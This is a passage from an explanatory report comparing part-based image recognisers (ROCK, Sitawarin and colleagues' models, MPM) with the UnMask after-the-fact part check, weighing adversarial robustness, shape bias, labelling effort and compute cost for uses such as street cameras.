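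Using parts made the models rely more on shape. Li and colleagues gave pictures of people the texture of a dog. A ResNet-50 labelled 22.8% of them "person" rather than "dog", and ROCK labelled 45.9% "person", so ROCK still relied on texture slightly more often than on shape. Sitawarin and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes. Normally trained part models classified 65.1% of these images correctly, compared with 58.6% for a ResNet-50. The part models also handled blur, noise and snow better. These gains are relevant to a street camera even if nobody attacks it.

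### Built-in parts or a later check

| | Later check (UnMask) | Label derived from parts (ROCK, Sitawarin and colleagues) | Parts used only in training (MPM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | stays as it is | needs replacing | needs retraining |
| Human input | part outlines, class-part table | part outlines; for ROCK also a list of touching pairs | part outlines |
| Work for each image | the protected model and a part finder | one segmenter and a small final step | same as an ordinary classifier |
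| What an operator sees | a label and the parts, which may disagree | a label and the parts behind it | a label |
| When the parts don't fit | alarm or new label | no alarm | no alarm |
| Published test by a fully informed attacker | none | yes | yes |

Labelling is the main burden in all three designs. The PartImageNet++ annotators spent about 8,000 hours on 91,000 photographs, or roughly five minutes each. But the recognisers don't need that many outlines. Sitawarin and colleagues outlined parts in only 2,000 of their 20,000 training photographs and let a segmenter label the rest. The resulting model classified 84.9% of unattacked and 39.8% of attacked photographs correctly, as well as it did with all the outlines. At five minutes each, 2,000 photographs would take about 170 hours to outline. Boxes around the parts worked nearly as well as outlines on two of the three datasets, and a single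 point in the middle of each part was better than no part labels.

ROCK needed even less for new classes. For 50 of its 125 classes, Li and colleagues kept the outlines for only ten photographs per class. Overall accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.1% without an attack, and from 31.3% to 29.6% under an attack limited to half a level. So adding a class such as "cargo bicycle" might take an hour of outlining if the segmenter has already learned parts from many other classes. A later check could use the same shortcuts for its part finder.

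Recognisers with built-in parts are faster than a check that runs a second large model. ROCK needs 8.7 billion operations per image, about twice as many as a ResNet-50. The models of Sitawarin and colleagues have only 4% more parameters than a ResNet-50, and MPM adds no computation once it is in use.

A recogniser that derives its label from parts can show an operator the wheel and saddle behind the label "bicycle". This helps with ordinary mistakes, such as a shopping trolley whose wheels the segmenter took for a bicycle's. It helps much less under attack, because the label follows from the parts and a successful attack usually changes both. The operator then sees, for example, a "bird" with a "wing" where the wheel is. When the parts are checked after recognition, the label and the parts come from different models, so they can contradict each other and reveal the attack. For the same reason,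 checking a part-based recogniser with its own segmenter is pointless.

The recognisers have passed a harder test than UnMask has, and their results also limit what to expect of a part check. By Tramèr's argument, a check that reliably handled changes of up to 16 levels would yield a classifier that resists changes of up to 8. For the 11 broad groups of PartImageNet, the best result at 8 levels in these studies is 44.5%, from a downsampled model that Sitawarin and colleagues trained on 40,000 photographs instead of 20,000. A claim that a part check on the same groups withstood changes of 16 levels on 80% of photographs would imply a classifier almost twice as good at 8 levels.

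The two approaches can also work together. A system could keep its detector, crop each detected object and pass the crop to a part-based recogniser with adversarial training. If the detector reported a bird and the recogniser a bicycle, the system would treat the label as doubtful. It would need no class-part table, because the small classifier learns from examples which parts belong to a bicycle. It would still have to handle riders, half-hidden bicycles and boxes that contain two objects, and an attacker could still optimise an image against both models at once. None of the three studies tested this combination.
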